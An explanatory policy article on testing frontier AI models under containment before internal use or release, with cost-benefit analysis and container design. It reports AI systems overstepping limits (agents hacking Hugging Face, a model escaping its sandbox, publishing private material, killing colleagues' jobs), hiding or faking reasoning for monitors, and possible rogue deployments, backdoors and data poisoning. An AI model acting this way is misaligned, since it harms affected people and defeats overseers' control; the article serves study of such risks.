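# Studying frontier AI models under containment before deployment, and how competition limits it

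## What does it mean to study a model in containment before deployment?

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train these models by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so its developer learns what a new model can do and tends to do mostly by testing it.

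Containment means limiting what a model can access, and who can access the model, while the developer trains and studies it. Studying a model in containment before deployment means testing it within those limits before putting it to work. Companies often use "deployment" to mean release, when people outside the company get access. But a company also deploys a model internally when its own staff use it for real work such as writing code, which usually happens before release.

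### One model from training to release

OpenAI published several accounts of GPT-6 Astra's development in the weeks before its release in September 2026, which makes it a convenient model to follow.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives this stage little more than a sentence about diverse datasets and the filtering of personal information. During pretraining, a model has no tools and cannot reach other systems, and only the staff who run the training have access to it. But its weights already exist, and someone could steal them. In its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, counts theft during training among the ways a model could cause harm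 before deployment.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earns a high score. Many of the tasks involve tools, so the model writes and runs code or works through a browser. A model that acts over many steps with tools is called an agent. It acts on real computers even before its release, and what it can reach depends on how well the developer has closed off the training environment. Until the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's research runs could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The company paused those runs after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes (isolated computer environments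 that confine a model's actions), tighter network controls, and monitoring of all RL training with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. These new rules applied to Astra, although it had no part in the incident.

Testing runs alongside training and becomes more intensive towards the end. The developer tests snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in training. Capability tests measure what the model can do when testers try to draw out its full ability. Alignment tests check whether it behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether it respects a restriction that prevents it from finishing a task. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, the highest level in its policy for severe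 risks. In further tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. These results led OpenAI to place the model at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

During such tests, only the testers can use the model. OpenAI's own evaluators tested Astra, and the company also planned to bring in government agencies and selected safety organisations. The model can reach a test environment, which the developer tries to seal off from everything else. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish automated comparisons with earlier models within days, and closer study of a model near a danger threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

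Then the company's own staff start to use the model. Before making Astra more widely available inside the company as a coding agent, OpenAI ran a set of alignment tests that could block internal use, and restricted the model's use for an initial period. It also encrypted the saved copies of the weights and monitored every use of the model with tools. Internal deployment is a big change because the users are now ordinary employees with work to finish, and the model acts on real code and infrastructure.

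Selected partners got access next, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, while paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to get it "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. In a staged release like this, the developer starts with a small group and widens access as evidence comes in. The model can now reach the partners' systems, and study often continues during this stage because developers also use early access to let outsiders look for faults.

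General release followed within the week. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened the model to its customers on 8 September, announcing it in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). At this point any paying customer can send requests to the model, though customers do not receive its weights. The model can reach whatever a customer connects it to, within the safeguards OpenAI has added, such as trained refusals and a monitor that can halt a task. The first outside access under the release came 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning about Astra.

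### Three proposals that share a name

People who ask for "testing before deployment" can mean three different things, depending on where in this sequence they want the gate.

Under study before release, a company must examine a model before the public can use it, but its staff may already have been using it every day for months. This is the most familiar of the proposals, and many companies have put some form of it in writing. The research organisation METR, which evaluates frontier models, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine of them. The "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy behind the Astra decisions, roughly means that the company will not deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

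Studying a model before internal deployment means testing it before the rest of the company can use it. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that tests timed for release cannot catch what a model does during training or while staff are using it. Anthropic introduced a period of restricted internal testing in February 2026 for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, Anthropic had previously allowed internal use as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests run during training. It held back the first usable version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours, when only a small group could work with it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel, and research leaders reviewed the findings before allowing wider internal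 use.

The third proposal requires evidence of safety before training continues, whether or not anyone deploys the model. The developer holds a training run until it has grounds to think that the model behaves as intended so far and that the training environment is secure. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026. It had stopped RL training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the large run on 28 August with new safety and security requirements.

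Written policies are less definite about this gate. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, though Anthropic has since replaced its policy. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, regardless of plans for release. This is related to requiring evidence about the model in training, but a developer could meet the requirement by guarding a run very well while still knowing little about what the run was producing.

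A company can adopt any one of these proposals without the others. It might study a model for three months before release but let the model write the company's code during that time. Or it might require evidence at every step of training and then release the finished model the next day. In August, for example, OpenAI had a large run on hold that was meant for future versions of Astra, while it continued to prepare the existing version for customers.

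### Contained, or only withheld

Containment limits both what a model can reach and who can access it, and OpenAI's measures of 7 August did both. Isolated test environments, sandboxes, and restricted access to networks and tools limited what Astra could reach, while encryption and stronger protection of the weights limited access by intruders and by employees who didn't need it.

The two kinds of limit fail differently. If a model acts beyond its intended reach, the developer may still control the computers it runs on and be able to shut it down. If the weights leak, someone else can run a copy without monitoring, and the developer cannot get it back. Both failures would happen at once if a model sent out its own weights, so developers keep the machines a model can act on separate from those that hold its weights. When an early version of Mythos Preview got out of its sandbox during a test,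 Anthropic pointed out that the sandbox was separate from the system holding the weights, and that the model had not shown it could reach them.

A model can also be contained in what it can reach but not in who can obtain it, or the reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can have a copy, but each user can still run that copy in a sealed sandbox. Astra was nearly the opposite after its release, because OpenAI guarded the weights closely while the model worked through browsers on its customers' behalf.

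A model can be withheld from the public without being contained. Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic decided against general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Inside Anthropic, the first early version had been available since 24 February 2026, and staff used the model widely. One early version published an employee's internal technical material on a public web page, which the employee had not wanted. When a researcher asked another early version to end a single evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Containment would have prevented both incidents, because the model would have had no access to a public web page or to colleagues' jobs. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with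 earlier versions.

An unreleased model's work can also leave the company. At the start of August 2026, a month before release, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematics problems. Each solution cost about $2,000 in tokens, the units of text that companies use to price a model's work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). The proofs did no harm, but OpenAI had to use the model before release to produce them. Outside evaluators have begun to examine this period between training and release. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how METR placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks. The tester was told to imagine being a malicious version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and to work out how to set up an unauthorised AI deployment within the company.

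A company can also withhold a model to different degrees. Anthropic later released a single new model in two forms. It offered Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. Whether such a model counts as released depends on which form is meant, who can use it, and what access it has to the outside world.

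### Race dynamics, and where the ideas came from

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to sacrifice care for speed because their rivals might. Suppose two companies finish similar models in March, and each would like three months to study its own. The first company fears that the second will launch in April and take its customers, so it cuts its study to one month. The second hears of the new date and cuts its own study to three weeks. Each would have kept to three months if it had been sure the other would too. OpenAI's written policy allows for a similar situation. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the company said it would consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

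Both ideas are older than the models they now apply to. In the 2010s, researchers wrote about containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), then a hypothetical system with roughly human ability across most tasks. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, defined containment as keeping such a system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while making sure testers could trust what they observed. They also listed requirements for a container. Their definition does not cover protecting the model's weights from outside thieves, a measure METR found in eleven of the twelve company policies.

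They were building on earlier work by Yampolskiy himself, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had played an AGI in an experiment and persuaded the people playing its gatekeepers to let it out, although they stood to lose money by doing so. Formal work on AI races dates from the same decade. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of competing AI teams.

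Competition was already a concern in early work on containment. One proposal was to let an AGI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions, so that it could not persuade people to release it. Babcock and colleagues accepted that this would work, but they thought such measures were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt and looked for less burdensome ones.

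## Why study a model before even its own developers use it?

Keeping a company's own staff away from a finished model is the kind of burden that Babcock and colleagues wanted to spare competitive projects. The model may be the best tool its engineers have ever had, and for every week it spends with testers they have to work with the previous one. The argument for accepting that cost has five premises:

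1. A model can do serious harm before its release, while the developer trains it or while staff use it.
2. The developer cannot undo some of that harm by switching the model off.
3. When training ends, the developer does not know whether the model has a fault that could lead to such harm.
4. Study in containment has a fair chance of finding the fault in time, and a better chance than watching the model while staff use it.
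5. The harm that study can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost of the delay.

A developer who accepts all five should study a model before using it. But the evidence for them is uneven, and some of it supports measures other than studying the model.

### Premise 1: harm before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR contrasts AI models with cars, toys and medical devices. Testing those products before sale makes sense because the main risk is to customers, who aren't exposed to it until they have the product. A powerful model can harm people who never become customers, and METR names three ways this could happen before release: someone steals the weights, someone inside the company misuses the model, or the model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

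Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a country trying to reach the leading edge has to steal a model soon after training, because a model stolen after release is already months old. They describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Neither case involved the theft of frontier weights, so they are better evidence of weak security than of the harm METR has in mind. Studying a model before internal use also does little to prevent theft, since the weights can still be stolen during the study. It can help the company decide how much protection the weights need, and if most staff have no access in the meantime, an intruder has fewer accounts to take over.

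How easily insiders could misuse a model depends on who can use it and what would stop them. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on the company's contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The lapse created an opportunity for misuse, but it isn't evidence that anyone took it. Studying a model first helps a company learn what the model could do for someone who wants to poison people. The company can then decide which staff should have it without filters, though the study won't reveal what those staff intend.

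Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also worries about insiders at the top of the company. Its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a developer whose models speed up its own research until its capabilities rival a state's, without outsiders noticing. A small group in that company, or one person, might then use the models to carry out a coup. Testing the model would not reveal this danger, because the model could be working exactly as designed. Apollo Research proposes mostly institutional remedies: rules on who may use which model, a board that oversees internal deployment, and disclosure to government agencies.

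Studying a model before internal use is most useful against unintended goals. METR's essay described agents that sabotage AI research, copy their own weights out of the company, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, which was largely speculation in January 2025. A year later, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It had access to the models' raw reasoning and to private information about how each company monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially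 within months.

The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor particularly relevant. Both factors seem more likely to have softened the findings than to have exaggerated them.

Anthropic takes the same possibility seriously. Its August 2026 risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its own models, lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Two involve other AI developers or governments. The other six could begin inside Anthropic with a model that no customer has used. These include holding back effort on safety research, leaving backdoors in code to help later models, and corrupting later models' training data.

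The premise therefore holds as a possibility. METR found that agents were plausibly able to start something small, but nobody has yet reported a catastrophe caused by an unreleased model.

### Premise 2: what a developer cannot undo

METR argues in its 2025 essay that training is much harder to reverse than use. If a company withdraws a model from the public, outsiders can no longer misuse it through the company's service. If staff stop using it too, the risks from internal use end. But the company still has the weights, and somebody can steal them unless security is strong.

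METR's description isn't strictly true, because a company could delete the weights, and that would reverse possession as long as no one else had a copy. In practice, a developer would be very reluctant to delete a model that cost a large sum to train (Delaney and Acharya put the largest runs at close to $1 billion in 2025), so the description fits how companies behave. It also supports taking precautions before training, as distinct from studying the model afterwards. If the danger begins when the weights exist, the company needs good security and a forecast of what the run will produce before it starts the run, and METR recommends both.

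METR's account of internal use now looks too optimistic. Anthropic's staff use their strongest models to write code and generate data. If a faulty model has written part of the training software or some of its successor's training examples, switching it off leaves that work in place. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by inserting as few as 100 poisoned examples into its training data. After a month of heavy use, a company would have to trace everything the model had worked on, which could easily take longer than the study the company had skipped.

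Apollo Research describes the same danger as a loop in which a model helps build a better model, which takes over as the company's automated researcher and helps build the next one. If one of these models secretly pursues goals of its own, it could influence every model that follows. This is the best reason to put the gate before internal use. A fault that could have been found in one contained model may, three months later, affect two or three models and the code they wrote.

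### Pathogens, reactors and where the comparison fails

METR wants strict security for models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons, just as society requires it from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. Apollo Research found that rules in chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation all govern how companies handle and use dangerous products, whether or not they ever sell them. Delaney and Acharya similarly note that a laboratory that keeps dangerous pathogens is regulated even if it has nothing to sell.

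The comparison shows that a product can be a public concern before it reaches the market, contrary to a common assumption. It is less helpful for deciding whether to study a model before its own developers use it, for several reasons.

An AI developer has to choose precautions for a new model before it knows what the model can do. A laboratory that works with a dangerous virus, by contrast, usually knows which virus it has and roughly how dangerous it is, and can choose its precautions accordingly. The developer can guess from the previous model's abilities, but the guess will be least accurate when the new model improves most.

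The laboratory also keeps the smallpox virus contained permanently. Contained study of an AI model is supposed to end with the model in use, which makes it more like a clinical trial than a high-security laboratory. But clinical trials are part of the consumer-product testing that METR considers inadequate for AI. Pathogens and reactors are therefore good precedents for early security, but rather poor ones for a period of study that ends in use.

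An inspector can weigh nuclear material and notice that some is missing, but a thief who copies a model's files leaves the originals in place. Unlike a virus, a model may also recognise a test and act differently, which makes good laboratory results harder to trust.

The last difference is that the law clearly covers people who handle plutonium, but may not cover a company's own use of its AI models. Apollo Research read more than twenty American and European laws and proposed laws on AI and found that some could cover such use, though often only under certain interpretations.

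### Premises 3 and 4: whether there is a fault, and whether study finds it

Incidents with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that minor faults are almost certain. Nobody can say how likely a catastrophic fault is, because nobody has seen one and minor incidents are weak evidence.

Developers are getting worse at measuring what they have built in at least one respect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic said in its August assessment that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. In the same assessment, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz thinks "low" is right but finds several of the supporting arguments weak, especially those that rely on how models behave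 in evaluations.

This uncertainty supports premise 3 and weakens premise 4. If the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, the company has more reason to study the model and less reason to expect the study to succeed. Delaney and Acharya mention a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved under specific conditions. The experiment shows that a model can pass the tests and still have such a fault, but it doesn't show how often these faults arise by themselves, because the researchers planted this one deliberately.

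A serious alternative to studying a model first is to let staff use it and watch closely. Real work puts a model in situations that no tester thought of. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of Anthropic's reasoning, considers pilot use inside the company valuable if the company monitors it properly. But a fault found this way has usually already had some effect, and the approach depends on the monitoring running. Anthropic's risk report discloses a case where unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them.

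A developer can combine study with pilot use by starting with sealed tests, then letting a few specialists do real but limited work, and only then admitting other staff. METR says that, at minimum, a company should test for dangerous capabilities before *widespread* internal use, which leaves room for a small pilot. Premise 4 is more convincing under this staged approach because it requires only that sealed tests find some of the worst faults before the model can reach anything important, not that they beat real use at finding every fault.

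### Premise 5: when study is worth its delay

The last premise weighs the harm that study could prevent against the loss from delay. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a dangerous fault, *d* the chance that study finds the fault in time, *H* the harm if the fault goes undiscovered, and *C* the loss from the delay.

Without study, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. With study, the harm only happens if the fault exists and the study misses it, so the expected harm falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*, and the developer also pays *C*. The difference between the two is *p* × *d* × *H*. Study is worth its delay when

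*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

"Finds in time" has to include acting on the fault, because a discovery that the company ignores prevents nothing. And *d* should exclude faults that the company would have caught anyway by monitoring the model at work. Otherwise the formula overstates the benefit of study.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a company is considering four weeks of study. It estimates the chance of a dangerous fault at 1%, the chance of finding it at 30%, the harm at $100 billion and the cost of the delay at $200 million. Study then prevents an expected $300 million of harm (0.01 × 0.3 × $100 billion), which is more than the delay costs, so it is worth doing. The table changes one input at a time.

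| Input (starting value) | Low value | Expected harm prevented | High value | Expected harm prevented | Study pays if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of a fault (1%) | 0.1% | $30 million | 5% | $1.5 billion | above 0.67% |
| *d*, chance of finding it (30%) | 10% | $100 million | 60% | $600 million | above 20% |
| *H*, harm ($100 billion) | $1 billion | $3 million | $10 trillion | $30 billion | above $67 billion |
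| *C*, cost of delay ($200 million) | $50 million | $300 million | $1 billion | $300 million | below $300 million |

Any of the four inputs can reverse the answer, but *H* has by far the most influence, because reasonable people disagree about it by factors of thousands. Four weeks of study will seem wasteful to someone who expects the worst case to be an expensive security breach, but well worth the delay to someone who thinks it could be a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. The quality of the tests matters less, because even a perfect study, with *d* at 100%, would prevent only a little over three times as much harm as the one in the example.

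Whether the study is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. METR's central point was that an unreleased model can harm people who have no dealings with the company. Suppose the company would bear 5% of the $100 billion, through lawsuits and lost business, and the public would bear the rest. Studying the model would then save the company an expected 0.01 × 0.3 × $5 billion, or $15 million, but cost it $200 million. A company that considers only its own finances will skip the study, even if no one there is reckless, although the world as a whole would gain from it.

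A company can also use the formula to decide how long to study a model. If four weeks of study cost $200 million, each week costs $50 million. With *p* at 1% and *H* at $100 billion, each percentage point added to *d* is worth $10 million. Suppose the first week adds 15 points, the second 8, the third 4 and the fourth 3, for a total of 30. The weeks are then worth $150 million, $80 million, $40 million and $30 million. The whole study is worth $300 million, which is more than it costs, but the last two weeks are each worth less than $50 million, so the company would do better to stop after two. If the harm were $1 trillion, all four weeks would be worth their cost.

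By this calculation, very short studies are worth their cost. One day costs about $7 million, so it is worthwhile if it adds at least three-quarters of a percentage point to *d*, which a first day of competent checks would very likely do. Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview is easy to justify in these terms. It is harder to explain why the hold should have ended after one day.

Applied week by week, the argument does not justify unlimited delay, even when *H* is as large as it would be for human extinction. Without the weekly comparison, so large an *H* would seem to justify any delay, however long and however unlikely the fault. But once the company would learn nothing from another week of study, that week adds nothing to *d*, and there is no reason to spend it on study whatever the size of *H*. There might still be a reason not to use the model at all, but that would be an argument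 for abandoning it or waiting for better tests.

### What companies do with unreleased models

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, work by agents and generating data. When Axios asked why the company was keeping Model 2 back, Anthropic replied that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. So it may have kept the model back for reasons other than safety. Mowshowitz suggests it might be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors.

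How much better Model 2 was than Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's AECI, an index that combines results from many standard tests into one score. Mowshowitz estimates that this lead equals about a month of progress. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If that difference is real, Model 2 improved most at the work that is Apollo Research's main concern.

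The interval between training and heavy use seems to have been short. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article on METR's later investigation of Anthropic, says the company finished training Model 2 in July 2026. Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July, so staff were using the model heavily within six weeks of the end of training, and perhaps within two. That would leave time for a study like the one in the example above, but not for a long one.

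METR later reviewed Anthropic's reasoning, with access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also thinks the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. An early warning is useful when it comes before what it warns of, but staff may already have been using these models when they crossed the threshold.

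The same investigation produced the best available figures on how far a company's internal models are ahead of its released ones. 新智元 lists Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October 2026, at 178.6 on the AECI, and the released models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 at 174.5 and 172.5. If 1.5 points is about a month of progress, Model 4 was almost three months ahead of Opus 5.5.

Contained study would also produce a gap like this, since a company that studies its models before release always has a better model than the public does, so the gap is not evidence of carelessness. The company's actions during that gap are what matter, and it used Model 2 for its own work.

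Unreleased models also change estimates of how fast AI is improving. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looks only at released models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos. Including the internal models makes the acceleration clear, at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR puts the true figure between roughly 1.3 and 3 times, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders who wait for a release to judge the state of the field are therefore relying on old information.

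The public can't fully check METR's conclusions. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, including staff interviews and test scores for internal models. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the evidence could help other developers go faster, which is a sensible reason to withhold it.

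*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a September briefing at which Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and often run without the usual safeguards. He thought this may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but did not name one. His colleague Sam Manning described agents that had tried to hide what they had done by altering records of their reasoning.

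Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models without their public safeguards during tests that went wrong, including the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. This is partly justified, because evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have to switch off whatever makes it refuse. But the sandbox is then the only barrier between the model and the outside world, so it has to be more secure than one around a model with its safeguards on. Chan's criticism is stronger when applied to ordinary work, because an engineer who wants help with code has no such reason to use a model without safeguards.

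For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that the models have become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some sources said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for whoever is monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

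The sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Still, the companies did not dispute the central fear in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which does not address what staff do with a model before then. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model for more security work. Anthropic thus accepts premise 1 in full, but it has not concluded that all its models need long study before staff can use them, and in August it saw no need to slow development broadly.

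According to Mills, one solution under discussion is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies permanently. If the five premises are right, this could be the worst available arrangement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues against it in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). He says that if a company can't trust its monitors to catch a model helping a stranger with a bioweapon, it can't trust them to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. He would let companies build new models using only models already available to the public.

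Patel overstates this when he calls the problems of public release a subset of the problems of building a successor. Huge numbers of strangers use a public model, and some will try one prompt after another until it helps them do harm. A company has far fewer staff and knows who they are, so a model could easily be safe with them and unsafe with the public. Internal use therefore often carries less risk of misuse. Patel is right about unintended goals, because the model inside the company has access to the code and the training data, and the public's copy does not.

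He also expects the gap between internal and released models to grow. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions that doesn't speed up research, while the research becomes more valuable as models get better at it. Delaney and Acharya predicted much the same in 2025, arguing that a company has little reason to sell its rivals a tool that would help them catch up. If these predictions are right, tests timed for release will come later and later in a model's working life, and some of the most capable models will never undergo them.

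### The benefits that delay withholds

The main objection to studying a model first is that a useful model does no good while it is held back. Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If the model would have sped up the search for a medicine, some patients get the medicine later. If it would have found a flaw in hospital software, the flaw goes unfixed for longer. A careful developer counts these harms as well as the harm that study prevents.

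The formula already includes these losses in *C*, and for a delay to internal use they are smaller than the objection suggests. While Anthropic's engineers wait for something like Model 2, no customer loses a product, because the company never planned to sell it. The public does lose whatever the engineers would have built sooner with the model's help, but that loss is indirect, and part of what they would have built sooner is the next model, which would also need studying.

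Defensive uses are a harder case, because a model that can find flaws in software can help people repair them, and attackers will not wait for the study to finish. But some defensive work can happen inside containment, as GPT-6 Astra's discoveries during OpenAI's tests showed. Testers can report such flaws to the people who maintain the software without giving anyone else access to the model. They can also warn the public about coming capabilities. METR gives the example of image generators. People who know that a model can produce extremely realistic pictures can learn to distrust pictures, even if they have never used the model.

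Delaney and Acharya propose using the time before release as an "adaptation buffer". Security firms would get the model before the public, so they could find and patch weaknesses before attackers can use a public version to exploit them. Contained study fits this plan if it happens before the firms get access. Defenders would start a few weeks later, but they would still have the model before anyone who buys access at release. Someone who cares about defence should object more to a general release that comes too early than to the study before it.

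The reply is limited because a buffer only works while attackers lack an equally capable model. If they have stolen one, or another developer has published the weights of one, they have better tools than defenders for as long as the study lasts. *C* then rises steeply and may exceed the harm the study could prevent. The developer would then have good reason to cut the study short for trusted defenders and give them a version that can find and repair flaws but has no access to the company's own code or training data. It would still have no reason to rush to use the model in its own research.

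## How are frontier models contained during training and testing?

Every proposal for contained study, even a short study to help defenders, assumes that the model stays contained while testers work on it. Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a developer has to test a system to learn whether it is safe to test. They imagined a very capable AI trained only to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code and reach the largest score it can store. The AI might do the same, then look for a bug in the software that imitates the game console, because a score stored outside the console could go higher still. Exploiting that second bug would let it run code on an ordinary server.

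### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for a container. They wanted it to hold even if the system inside was much more intelligent than its developers had expected. They conceded that no software of the time met all six. Disconnecting the computer from every network would not meet them all either, because it does not protect the hardware or the records of the test.

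*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) divides a sandbox into eight parts: the system under test, the simulated environment around it, the boundary, the inputs that testers can vary, the monitors, the means of intervening, the evidence the test produces, and the remaining risk. Most of the 2016 requirements fit loosely into this scheme.

| What a container should do (2016) | What could happen otherwise | Closest part of the 2026 scheme |
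|---|---|---|
| Block unintended ways in and out | The model reaches the internet, or stores information for a later test | Boundary |
| Protect logs and debugging data | Testers see only what the model chose to show them | Evidence |
| Run reliable checks that can shut the system down | The model misbehaves and keeps going | Monitors and means of intervening |
| Make runs reproducible | Testers see a strange behaviour once and can't study it again | Inputs and evidence |
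| Reset the hardware securely | Changes that the model made to the machine affect the next test | Boundary |
| Isolate tests from each other | Two experiments on the same hardware exchange information | Boundary |

The older list doesn't include the imitation world or the remaining risk. Babcock and colleagues mainly wanted a container the AI couldn't escape, whereas Singh and colleagues also ask what a test inside the sandbox can show about the world outside. In their hypothetical example, a robot controller passes many simulated tests but then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulation used an idealised gripper. Their rule is that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on, so thousands of simulated successes don't make up for one missing measurement of the real gripper.

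Singh and colleagues cover much more than frontier models. They describe five overlapping types of sandbox: simulations, digital twins (virtual copies linked to a physical object), environments for staging attacks, trials supervised by a regulator, and environments for agents. A developer training a frontier model needs an environment for agents that can also withstand attacks from the agents inside it.

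### What changed when the system inside became an agent

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought it should be possible to treat an AGI as a series of calculations whose results depend only on their inputs, with a container preventing anything else from happening. But an agent can't learn to program without running its programs, or learn to do research without searching for pages and opening them, so its training environment has to supply programming tools, a browser and files. These are all ordinary software that processes whatever the model writes, and a fault in any of them could give the model a way out. In August 2026, OpenAI therefore began to require stronger sandboxes for model-written code and for software that might be compromised while processing the model's output.

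Agents also work for much longer than earlier models did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and it suspended access while it built new tests.

Some security specialists concluded from that summer's incidents that sandboxes were no longer good enough. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture called for a "true air gap", with the model running on dedicated machines that have no physical connection to the internet or other systems. Andrew Scott of Todyl, a security company, said that developers should definitely consider one.

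An air gap would be the surest way to keep a model off the internet, but it has drawbacks that Babcock and colleagues had already described. It makes the developers' work much harder, and people struggling with a technical problem tend to create unplanned connections. It also leaves most of the six requirements unmet. A short test of a model's most dangerous skills may well be worth the inconvenience. For months of training across a large data centre, OpenAI chose to cut the model off from the internet but keep the connections its engineers need to run and monitor the experiment.

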